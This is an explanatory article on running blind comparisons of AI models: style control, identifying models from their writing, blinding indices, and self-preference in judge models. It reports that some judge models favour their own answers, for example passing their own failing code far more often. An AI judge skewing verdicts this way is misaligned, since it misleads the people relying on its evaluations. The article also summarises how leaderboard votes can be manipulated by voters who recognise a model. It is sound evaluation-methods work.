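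Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients refer to one standard deviation of each feature, as is usual, a length advantage of that size would raise the win rate in an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. After controlling for all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

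The adjustment doesn't prove that the models that fell had been winning unfairly. A longer answer may contain a helpful explanation, and the adjustment could remove credit for it. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Style also affects votes differently depending on the task, and Arena returned its search board to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings in August 2025 for this reason. Arena has also experimented with controlling for emojis and positive or negative tone, which are even harder to separate from substance because someone asking for advice may want a warm tone.

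If customers will see the answers as the model wrote them, the unadjusted votes are closer to what those customers would prefer. The adjusted rating is more relevant if the company plans to limit answers to 100 words, but it would be better to include that limit in the system prompt during the test, because style control can only estimate how a model would do at a different length.

### SEAL Showdown

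In Showdown, which Scale AI launched in September 2025, users chat with a model of their choice, and the app occasionally asks them to compare that model's next answer with one from another model. They can decline before seeing either answer, which stops them from skipping comparisons because of what the models wrote. The app hides the models' names until the user votes, and the conversation then continues from the winning answer.

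This tests models during ordinary use, but one of the models being compared always wrote the preceding replies, which gives it an advantage or disadvantage. Scale AI includes a term for this in its calculation and also controls for length, Markdown and loading time.

Longer answers tended to win. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Before any adjustment, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first and GPT-5 Chat second. With all three controls, GPT-5 Chat rose to first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to fourth, mostly because its answers were long. Controlling for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but with all three controls it was ninth again.

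Surprisingly, people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a long wait with careful thought, but warns that some unmeasured factor could be responsible. That factor could be answer quality, if models that reason for longer sometimes write better answers. Controlling for loading time would then penalise them for real quality. The control also doesn't show whether customers would accept the wait in daily use, when they may be less patient than during a single test.

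Scale AI allowed each verified Showdown user only one account, which makes manipulation harder. But the users were an unusual group, with a median age of 31 and 57% holding a graduate or professional degree. A shop with older or less educated customers has good reason to collect its own votes.

### Whether blind votes reward correct answers

The most serious objection to blind voting is that people may choose the answer that looks better over the one that is right. Hiding the models' names does not prevent this. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may be unable to spot an error, but can easily see which answer is clearer and more detailed. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, describes rankings based on such votes as measures of preference, not direct measures of factual accuracy.

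Some evidence supports the objection. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 untied votes. Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of ten models from 365 points to 208, which lowers the best model's expected win rate against the worst from 89% to 77%. People's ratings put the models in a fairly similar order to a range of benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.73 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship), but the correlation with the competition mathematics test AIME 2026 was only 0.10. With ten models, though, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, so the real relationship with mathematics could be much stronger or weaker.

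Questions with known answers allow a more direct test. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) used five benchmarks covering subjects such as school mathematics, graduate-level science and factual trivia. They removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. A judge model then saw pairs of these answers, without the answer key, and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt computed Bradley–Terry ratings from these choices and compared the ranking with the models' actual accuracy.

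The two rankings were very similar on four of the five benchmarks, with only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. On the graduate science benchmark, for example, that was 4 of the 45 pairs among ten models. Controlling for style and for the judge's preference for related models made little difference.

On the fifth benchmark, a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, the main judge, OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b, answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly. When it compared two answers, its choices still put about 80% of the model pairs in the right order, compared with about 62% when it marked each answer as right or wrong. Comparing two answers therefore seems to require less knowledge than marking one. But this depended heavily on the judge. Two other weak judges, phi-4 and gemma-3-27b-it, put only 58% and 62% of pairs in the right order by comparing answers, when guessing would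 give 50%.

In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the result. Yet the more accurate model tended to win. One reason was "echo", Remeli and Hardt's term for when a model finishes its answer and then keeps repeating itself. They tested this by adding repetition to answers that had none. When both answers were right or both were wrong, adding repetition to the first answer cut that answer's chance of winning from 65% to 29%. When only one answer was right, the added repetition made no detectable difference, although that test used just 108 pairs.

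The judges were therefore influenced by presentation, but here poor presentation was a sign of a less accurate model. On one benchmark, the proportion of answers with echo ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 98% for a very small Qwen model. Echo would probably be much less useful for choosing between two leading commercial products, which seldom repeat themselves this way. The benchmark rankings also covered models of very different ability, and Remeli and Hardt removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. When they put such models back for the mathematics benchmark, agreement fell only slightly.

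The study is good evidence that pairwise comparisons can recover an accuracy ranking, but it does not show that Arena's votes do so. The judges were language models, and Remeli and Hardt explicitly asked them about correctness. Arena's voters are people who choose whichever answer they think is better, often after a quick read. The study also didn't test models that a company had trained to win comparisons. Such training could improve a model's presentation without improving its accuracy, which would weaken the link between the two.

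Many prompts, such as requests for creative writing, advice or summaries, have no correct answer. Creative writing alone made up about 12% of the prompts in LMArena's 2025 data. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether pairwise rankings reflect correctness in open-ended tasks. The objection that they may not is much weaker for some of these tasks, because clarity and tone are part of what the user wants. It remains serious for open-ended answers that contain factual claims, such as medical advice, where a pleasant answer can be dangerously wrong. Raters need expertise or time to check those claims before they vote.

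Another limitation of pairwise votes is that they only compare models with each other. If two models both give customers the wrong refund policy, one of them will still win. The shop can first check answers about refunds, delivery and opening hours against its actual policies and record each model's error rate. Raters can then vote blind on the pairs in which both answers are correct, and on the prompts that have no right answer. The shop should reject a model that makes too many errors, however many votes it wins.

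## Checking whether the models stayed anonymous

Raters may still know which model wrote an answer after an evaluator removes its name. The answer itself can reveal the name, and models write differently enough for software, and perhaps some people, to tell them apart. An evaluator can check by asking raters to guess the model, although the guesses are easy to misread.

### What gives a model away

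The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) did this on Arena to find out which companies had made the unreleased models competing there under code names. Asking "Who are you?" matched 64 models to 10 companies but left another 14 unattributed. The questioning was not meant to affect the ranking, and Arena discards votes from such conversations.

A model can also be recognised without its name. It may refuse a request that most others accept, or lack information about a recent election, which suggests roughly when its training data ended. If answers appear as the models write them, a regular user may recognise a model by its speed. Some interfaces also show how many tokens an answer used, and because companies divide text into tokens differently, the count can help identify the company. An evaluator can hide speed and token counts by showing only finished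 answers, but can't hide refusals and missing information this way because they are part of the answers.

Models differ even in their one-word answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a method that profiles 94 models by how often each gives a particular reply to prompts such as "Name a smell" or "Name a villain". The method then attributes a new set of replies to the model whose profile fits them best.

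### Telling models apart by their writing

For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and collected 11,000 answers from each. They used 10,000 answers per model to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and tested it on the rest. It identified the correct model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To find out which features distinguished the models, they altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

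| What the classifier saw | Right model named |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Answers summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Word choice was a strong clue. GPT-4o often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude more often used "according to" and "based on". Paraphrasing and translation changed most of the words but barely reduced accuracy, so the models' responses must also have differed in content. Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance.

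Newer models are still recognisable. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from different families, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, and identified the right one 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The lower accuracy doesn't show that models have grown more alike, because this study had more candidates, a simpler classifier and only 799 prompts. Accuracy was still 56% after the researchers paraphrased the answers and removed their formatting, capitals and punctuation.

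The classifier was right about 95% of the time on arguments and advice and 88% on creative writing, but only 36% when the models had rewritten a supplied text. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports a similar result for research abstracts polished by four models. A classifier based on Sun and colleagues' method reached about 60% accuracy on them, against 25% by chance. It is therefore probably easier to keep a test blind when the task is editing than when it is advice.

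Identifying which model wrote a text no longer requires training a classifier. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed five current models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for almost all of them. In their explanations, the detectors associated GPT with hedged claims, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés.

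The detectors were much worse at naming exact versions. Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Two models from the same company may therefore be fairly well hidden, but a Claude model and a GPT model are not, because recognizing the company is enough to tell them apart. The detectors also made consistent mistakes. The three best attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Wrong guesses can bias votes too, since a rater who made the same mistake might favor Kimi because of Claude's reputation.

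### What raters can recognise

People seem to be much worse at this than software. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, participants judged whether Japanese texts came from a person or an AI. They did best on texts by Claude 3.5, which 56.8% attributed to an AI, while only 31.5% recognised human writing as human. Telling two AI models apart is a different task, though, and may be easier for someone who uses one of them every day. A rater working at home could also paste the answers into a chatbot and ask which model wrote them.

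Evaluators sometimes accidentally make models easier to recognise. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, reviewers scored three models' answers to 40 questions under the codes A, B and C. Each letter stood for the same model throughout, so a reviewer who recognised A once could identify it on every other question. The paper calls its method "model-name blinding" and warns that style could still have revealed which model wrote an answer. Shuffling the letters for each question, as Surge AI did for each conversation, stops reviewers from using a letter to track a model they have already recognised.

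Many studies report less than this. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool* (Ye, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 137 chatbot studies, which found that basic safeguards, including blinding evaluators, were often poorly described or missing.

### Voters with a favourite

Recognition is a bigger problem on public sites, where some voters have a stake in the result. An employee or admirer of a company who recognises its model can vote for it regardless of its answer, and the site will count the vote as blind. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested this on an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena. With no bot protection or other defences in place, an attacker who could identify models with over 95% accuracy needed roughly a thousand votes to change the ranking. The researchers then worked with Arena's developers on countermeasures.

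A platform can't do much about how models write, so its defences are mostly aimed at voters. It can limit each person to one account, as Showdown does, filter out odd voting patterns, as Arena does, and block automated voting. These measures work less well against a sincere fan who votes a few times a week, because that person's votes look like ordinary taste. A company running a private test can more easily avoid this problem by choosing raters with no stake in the outcome.

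### Asking raters to guess

To check whether a clinical trial stayed blind, some researchers ask patients which treatment they think they received. An evaluator can similarly ask raters which model they think wrote an answer, with "don't know" as an option. The question should come after the rater's last vote and before anyone reveals the names. If it came after the first vote, raters would start looking for clues.

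Bang's blinding index, a measure from 2004, summarises the guesses:

index = share of correct guesses − share of wrong guesses

Suppose that, out of 100 raters, 55 guess correctly, 25 guess wrongly and 20 say they don't know. The index is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. It would be 1 if everyone guessed correctly, −1 if everyone guessed wrongly, and 0 if right and wrong guesses were equally common. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.47, so some raters probably had a real clue, but it is unclear how many.

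Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, say researchers usually call blinding successful if the blinding index is within 0.2 of zero, or 0.3 under a looser rule. They describe these limits as ad hoc and recommend relying more on the index itself and its margin of error. In one trial they reanalysed, cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer had first interpreted a scan. The index was 0.07 for the AI's interpretations and 0.09 for the sonographers', so the cardiologists could hardly tell the two apart.

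Another of their examples suggests that "don't know" is usually an honest answer. In a trial of statins, researchers asked people who had answered "don't know" to guess anyway, and 124 of the 246 who guessed were right, almost exactly half. But a large number of "don't know" answers can hide a leak. If 15 raters guess correctly, none guess wrongly and 85 don't know, the index is only 0.15, even though everyone who guessed was right. It is therefore best to publish all three counts.

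If raters see answers one at a time, the evaluator should also calculate the index separately for each model. In an acupuncture trial, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that it was real, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 who received a sham treatment also guessed real acupuncture, which gives an index of −0.81. Most patients assumed their treatment was real. Similarly, raters who attribute every answer to ChatGPT because they know it best would appear to recognise ChatGPT perfectly. This can't happen when raters see two answers side by side and know that each model wrote one.

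### Chance with more than two candidates

An index of zero means chance only if there are two candidates. With four, a rater who guesses at random is right 25% of the time and wrong 75% of the time, which gives an index of −0.50. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues warn that Bang's index is poorly suited to more than two groups. A simple correction is to divide the share of wrong guesses by the number of candidates minus one:

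adjusted index = share correct − share wrong / (number of candidates − 1)

Suppose 40 of 100 raters pick the right model out of four, 40 pick a wrong one and 20 say they don't know. Random guessing would have produced only 20 correct answers among the 80 guesses, so the raters did better than chance. The adjusted index is 0.40 − 0.40/3, or about 0.27, while the ordinary index is zero, which wrongly suggests perfect blinding.

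The correction assumes that each model wrote the same number of answers. If the numbers differ, the chance level can change. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts judged whether the therapist in each transcript was a person or an AI, and 56% of their judgements were right. The paper compares this with a chance level of 67%, because an AI had played the therapist in two-thirds of the transcripts.

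Comparing the experts with a 67% baseline is too strict, because it assumes they answered "AI" every time. They gave that answer about 56% of the time, and random guesses in that proportion would be right about 52% of the time (0.56 × 0.67 + 0.44 × 0.33). The experts therefore did slightly better than chance, though the study found no statistically significant difference in how often they marked AI and human transcripts as AI.

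### Correct guesses based on quality

A rater can guess correctly without recognising the model. Suppose raters believe Claude is the better of two models and always guess that it wrote the answer they preferred. If Claude's answers win 70% of the votes on merit, 70% of the guesses will be right and the index will be 0.40. The name did not influence their votes, because they chose the answer first and guessed the name from that choice. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, uses "unblinded" to mean only that people guessed correctly more often.

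Ties can help show whether raters are recognising a model's style or guessing from the quality of its answers. When a rater found both answers equally good, they could not use quality to guess which model wrote which. If raters still identify the models well over half the time on those pairs, they are probably recognising the style. The evaluator can also ask raters what they based each guess on, such as quality ("It was the better answer") or style ("Claude always ends like that").

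Correctly recognizing the source of an answer doesn't necessarily change how people rate it. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers by therapists and language models, and their ability to tell the two apart did not significantly predict their ratings. This is mildly reassuring, but the result may not carry over to comparisons between rival AI companies' models, and the study could have missed a small effect.

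### Normalising style or leaving it in

If raters recognise the models too often, the evaluator can make the answers more alike. A mild approach is to tell every model to write plain text or stay under 100 words, and a stronger one is to have another model rewrite every answer. Neither does much to stop software from recognising the models. When Sun and colleagues gave such instructions to four small models, their classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% with plain text and 93.0% with the word limit. Mahbub and Feng (2026) found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that rewriting can even backfire when a language model is the judge. Human raters probably depend more on visible layout, so plain text may hide the models better from them, but this is a guess.

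If answers are changed to hide which model wrote them, raters no longer see what a customer would get, including any layout or tone that would be a good reason to choose a model. If another model rewrites the answers, it may also correct or introduce errors, and the votes would then partly measure the rewriter's work.

The evaluator can sometimes remove headings and bold type with little loss. Doctors who are only checking whether medical claims are true lose little, and a shop whose website displays only plain text loses nothing.

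For most buying decisions, it is better to leave the answers' style unchanged and report how often raters guessed the model correctly, guessed wrongly or didn't know. Readers can then decide how far to trust the votes. If the style is normalised, they can't tell how the original answers would have done. If raters often recognised the models and the result was close, the evaluator can follow up with a label swap on the same answers.

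## Hiding names from a language model that acts as judge

Evaluators who replace human raters with a judge model still need to hide the names. The judge may also be comparing a rival's answer with its own, and hiding the names does not remove its tendency to favour its own answers, which researchers call "self-preference". Judge models are easy to test for bias because an evaluator can show one the same text under four different names in four separate conversations, and nothing carries over between them.

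### What a label does to a verdict

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* describes a test of this kind from August 2025. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. The same models then judged all 30 posts with no names, with the correct names, and with two sets of wrong names. They voted for the best post under each title and scored every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

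Posts generally did better under the name "Claude" and worse under the name "Gemini." As a judge, Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names and 60% with the correct names, but only 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without names, 11.3% with the correct names, and 51.4% when they carried Claude's name. Across the experiment, changing the names moved votes by up to 50 percentage points and quality scores by up to 12. Votes probably moved more because a judge has to pick one winner, so a small change in how it rates the posts can change its vote.

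Ten titles is a small sample, and the paper gives no margins of error, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also can't separate self-preference from reputation. When Claude votes for posts labelled "Claude", it may be favouring itself or a well-regarded brand.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) raised this objection in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* and designed an experiment without brand names. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked the 20 most useful story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence options, and did so 30 times. The models wrote no prose of their own, so no judge could recognise its own phrasing. The same models then scored these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. The labels identified a selection only as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model".

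For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly equally without labels. They then showed the judge every selection under both an "own" label and an "other" label. Scores were 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label, and all ten judges favored it. Which model had actually made the selection had no detectable effect. Compared with no label, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for the "other" label.

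In a follow-up that scored written research proposals from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Deleting company names is therefore not enough if the prompt still asks a model to compare "your draft" with "the alternative".

Other kinds of label can matter more. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Science Advances, November 2025), Germani and Spitale had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. The models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, which named either no author, a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer.

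Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, by 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's sovereignty was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". The reason given in its output was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle.

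Attributing the statements to an unnamed language model changed average agreement by less than one point. Telling a judge that it was the author usually lowered its agreement slightly, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found. The tasks were very different, though, since agreeing with an opinion differs from rating the quality of work. Germani and Spitale's results are good evidence that a judge can evaluate the same text differently because of its stated source, but we can infer little from them about how far the name "GPT" or "Claude" would shift a product comparison.

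### Self-preference without a label

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that names had little effect on self-preference, but the bias varied a good deal from judge to judge. The study's main test used 620 questions from practising US doctors. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven judges. All eight judged the same text, so a model did not appear biased just because it wrote good answers.

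With names hidden, all eight judges favoured their own answers. The bias ranged from 0.32 places out of eight for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting wins would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its rivals' answers, but the other judges also ranked them highly, and its bias was only 0.97 places.

Precise marking criteria don't eliminate self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether computer code would pass particular tests, then could check the answers with a program. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if the code was its own as it was for an unrelated model's code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of twelve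 judges showed a statistically clear bias. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, which could easily change the order of leading models.

Some researchers think that most measured self-preference is confusion. A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, it has no preference for its own work. When they applied this check to the methods of four earlier studies, confusion accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average.

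Chae and colleagues' unlabelled test also supports the sceptics. Seven of their ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But the difference shrank to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and how strict the judges were, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

These are strong objections to many older figures, but they don't show that an unlabelled judge is impartial. Chae and colleagues removed the prose, which is probably where a model's preference for its own work is strongest. Roytburg and colleagues mostly tested older models, and some of those still showed a clear bias. Confusion also doesn't explain the medical results well. A judge that ranked answers at random would place every model near the middle, at 4.5. That would raise the weak Qwen answers and lower the strong ones from Claude Opus 5 and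 GPT-5.6 Terra, but when those two models were judges, both moved their own answers up.

A more likely explanation is that a model writes and judges answers by similar standards. This may not be deliberate favouritism, but it has the same effect on a ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol may also have sometimes been right about its own answers when the other seven judges were wrong. The researchers had not yet completed a review by doctors that could settle this.

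### Disguising the author

If judges favour text they recognise as their own, disguising that text might reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng tried this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model gave an answer and a short reason. They looked at pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and its competitor's was right, so a vote for itself was clearly a mistake.

In one study, another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality, but the judges recognised their own answers less often and made fewer mistakes. For example, the share of cases in which Mistral Small chose the correct answer rose from 26.8% to 33.5%, and Kimi K2's rose from 28.8% to 32.2%. Both still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three.

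Mahbub and Feng then disguised the answers more thoroughly by having the judge rewrite its competitor's answer in the judge's own style. Self-preference went up instead of down. Without a difference in style, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. Style also mattered, since the three stronger models were more willing to accept a competitor's correct answer when it came with reasoning they had written themselves.

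An evaluator can disguise the style of a model's answer, but can't disguise its claims without changing the answer. Disguising the style may also have little benefit. When Roytburg and colleagues retested this set-up, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' wrong answers. Two smaller models showed no self-preference. For most product comparisons, it is simpler to leave the answers unchanged and choose the judges more carefully.

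### Running the judges

The evaluator should start by removing model and company names from the prompts, answers and file names, along with any wording that identifies the judge's own answer. This takes almost no effort, and the label experiments show that it can prevent large errors. University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* suggests running the same questions with and without naming the source, which would show how much a label affects a particular judge.

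Judges can also favour whichever answer comes first or second, so each pair should go to the judge twice, with the order swapped. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins, and otherwise the result is a tie. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used this rule with five judges and 4,000 pairs of unlabelled answers from Arena. The judges gave consistent verdicts on 78.5% to 89.4% of the pairs. Mahbub and Feng instead discarded inconsistent verdicts. Either rule is workable, but the evaluator should report how often verdicts were inconsistent, because a judge is of little use if its verdicts often depend on the order of the answers.

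Using judges from several providers reduces the influence of any one model's preferences. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among judges from five model families was at least as accurate as the individual judges and showed less self-preference, though some remained. The improvement came mainly from including good judges, and less from the variety of families. Pairwise judging also has a drawback, because judges in these tests showed much more self-preference when they chose between two answers than when they assessed answers one at a time.

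### Leaving out a judge's verdicts on its own family

Even in a panel of eight, one biased judge can change the order. The medical study's main ranking includes each model's verdict on its own answers. If O is a model's average rank from the other seven judges and B is its self-preference, it ranks itself at O − B. The average from all eight judges, M, is therefore:

M = (7 × O + O − B) / 8 = O − B / 8

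Rearranging this gives O = M + B / 8. GPT-5.6 Sol had an average rank of 4.30 and a self-preference of 2.94, so the other judges gave it an average rank of about 4.30 + 2.94 / 8 = 4.67. The table shows the same calculation for the four models in the middle of the ranking. A lower number means a better rank.

| Model | Average from all eight judges | Rank it gave itself | Average from the other seven |
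|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 2.84 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 1.73 | 4.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 3.82 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 4.03 | 4.71 |

Without the self-judgements, Claude Sonnet 5 moves ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which falls almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The new ranking still isn't entirely fair. Sol is judged by GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from the same company. Sol also judges Sonnet, and whenever it ranks its own answer first, it moves its rivals down. To compare Sol and Sonnet, an evaluator could count only the judges made by companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, which here are the Google and Qwen models. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends a similar rule for majority votes, which excludes any judge that shares a lineage with the system it is judging.

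A judge can be related to a model from another company. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favour related "student" models, such as those trained on text the judge generated. Outsiders often can't find out what a commercial model was trained on, so an evaluator who excludes every judge from the same company as the model being tested may still use a related one.

A judge that scores its own work highly may be lenient with all models rather than biased towards itself. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing, Gemini 3 Pro scored its own work 0.62 points above the average from the other three judges. But it gave its top score to 19 of 23 models, so it was probably lenient in general. Removing a judge that shares a provider with the model being scored may also not lower that model's rank. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how original models' writing is,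 did this for four models, and none of them fell in the ranking.

It is therefore best to publish the ranking both with and without the judges' verdicts on their own families. An evaluator who can afford only one judge should choose it from a company with no model in the test. If that is impossible, outside judges can at least repeat part of the judging. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a paper on a policy assistant for students, did this after its judge, GPT-5.4, ranked itself first of seven models. Two outside judges put the other models in much the same order. But the published correlations with GPT-5.4 left out its own entry, so they don't show whether it deserved first place.

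### Checking the judges against people

Removing self-judgements doesn't correct a judge's other preferences. Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking of nine models with the ranking from human votes on the same answers. Of the 36 possible pairs of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each put 34 in the same order as the voters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matched the voters on 21, when guessing would give 18. Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's models and did not favour OpenAI's, so leaving out its judgements of OpenAI's models would not have helped.

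More capable judges didn't always agree with the voters more often either. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each put 30 pairs in the same order as the voters, fewer than the cheaper Haiku. Their verdicts weren't necessarily worse, because a stronger model may notice errors that voters miss.

Agreement between judges cannot replace human votes. Voters had a clear favourite in 23 pairs of models. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the other. Luna reached a clear verdict on 14 of the 23 and agreed with the voters on only 7. Accepting Luna's verdicts only when Haiku agreed removed most of Luna's mistakes, but left verdicts on just 8 pairs. Han and Kim cite an Arena analysis in which the human voter agreed with twelve unanimous judges only 60.6% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from individual voters with unusual tastes.

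An evaluator can calibrate a judge by having several people judge a random sample of the pairs without seeing the names. How often these people agree with one another is a realistic target for the judge. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, compared its three judge models with three professional annotators on 300 samples and found a correlation of 0.78. With 300 pairs, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

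The evaluator should then check the agreement separately for each company's models. A judge that matches human judgments 80% of the time overall could still be unsuitable if most of its errors favour one company. If the answers contain medical or legal claims, experts need to judge the calibration sample.

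## Testing named products at their own best settings

In most blind comparisons, raters see two finished answers in identical windows. This compares the writing fairly but leaves out much of what companies charge for, such as tools, memory and speed. An evaluator can include most of these in the test, often without revealing the products' names.

### What a plain chat window leaves out

Suppose an office wants a model to read forty contracts and make a spreadsheet of their renewal dates. A blind test made of single chat questions would be little help in choosing one, because raters would not see whether a model can open the files, look up a missing address on the web, or remember what it read days earlier. They also would not see how it handles long inputs, which are common in this sort of work. Arena reports that about 32% of recent sessions in Agent Mode, its service for longer tasks, ended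 with at least 128,000 tokens of input, and 8% with at least a million.

Evaluators often give every model the same system prompt and leave its reasoning effort at the default, which may suit one model better than another. Blind ratings also don't reflect price, because the raters aren't paying, or speed, because evaluators usually show both answers at the same time.

Evaluators can hide the models' names without most of these omissions. Raters can judge a finished spreadsheet without knowing which model made it, while the evaluator records what it cost and how long it took. The exceptions are features that raters have to experience themselves, such as a company's own app, which would reveal the model's name.

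### The name, the harness and the average

When two quite different models look alike in a blind test, the cause is often that every model ran in the same harness, or that the evaluator pooled all the tasks into one score, rather than the blinding itself. Named benchmarks also use a shared harness and pooled scores.

The harness alone can substantially change a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out as it plays. ARC Prize, which built the benchmark, reports GPT-6 Astra's results in two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, which is the same for every provider, the model scored 62.7% at its "max" effort setting. In a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations, it scored 98.6% at that setting and 99.9% at a lower one. The "max" run also cost less in this second harness,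 at $17,332 instead of $26,098.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how this can happen, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them. In this unblinded test, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

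Pooling can be just as misleading. Suppose a model wins 70% of its coding comparisons and 40% of its writing comparisons. If coding makes up a share c of the prompts, its overall win rate is:

c × 70% + (1 − c) × 40%

If coding makes up a fifth of the prompts, the total is 14 + 32 = 46%, so the model looks worse than its rival. If coding makes up three fifths, the total is 42 + 16 = 58%, and the model looks clearly better.

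The two models tie when exactly a third of the prompts are about coding. Neither model has changed, and revealing their names would not change any total.

Publishing a score for each kind of task would fix this, because readers could weight the scores by their own needs. A firm whose work is half coding would expect this model to win 55% of the time. The model would have won about 48% of the time on Arena's 2025 prompts, 26% of which were coding, and about 44% on Showdown's.

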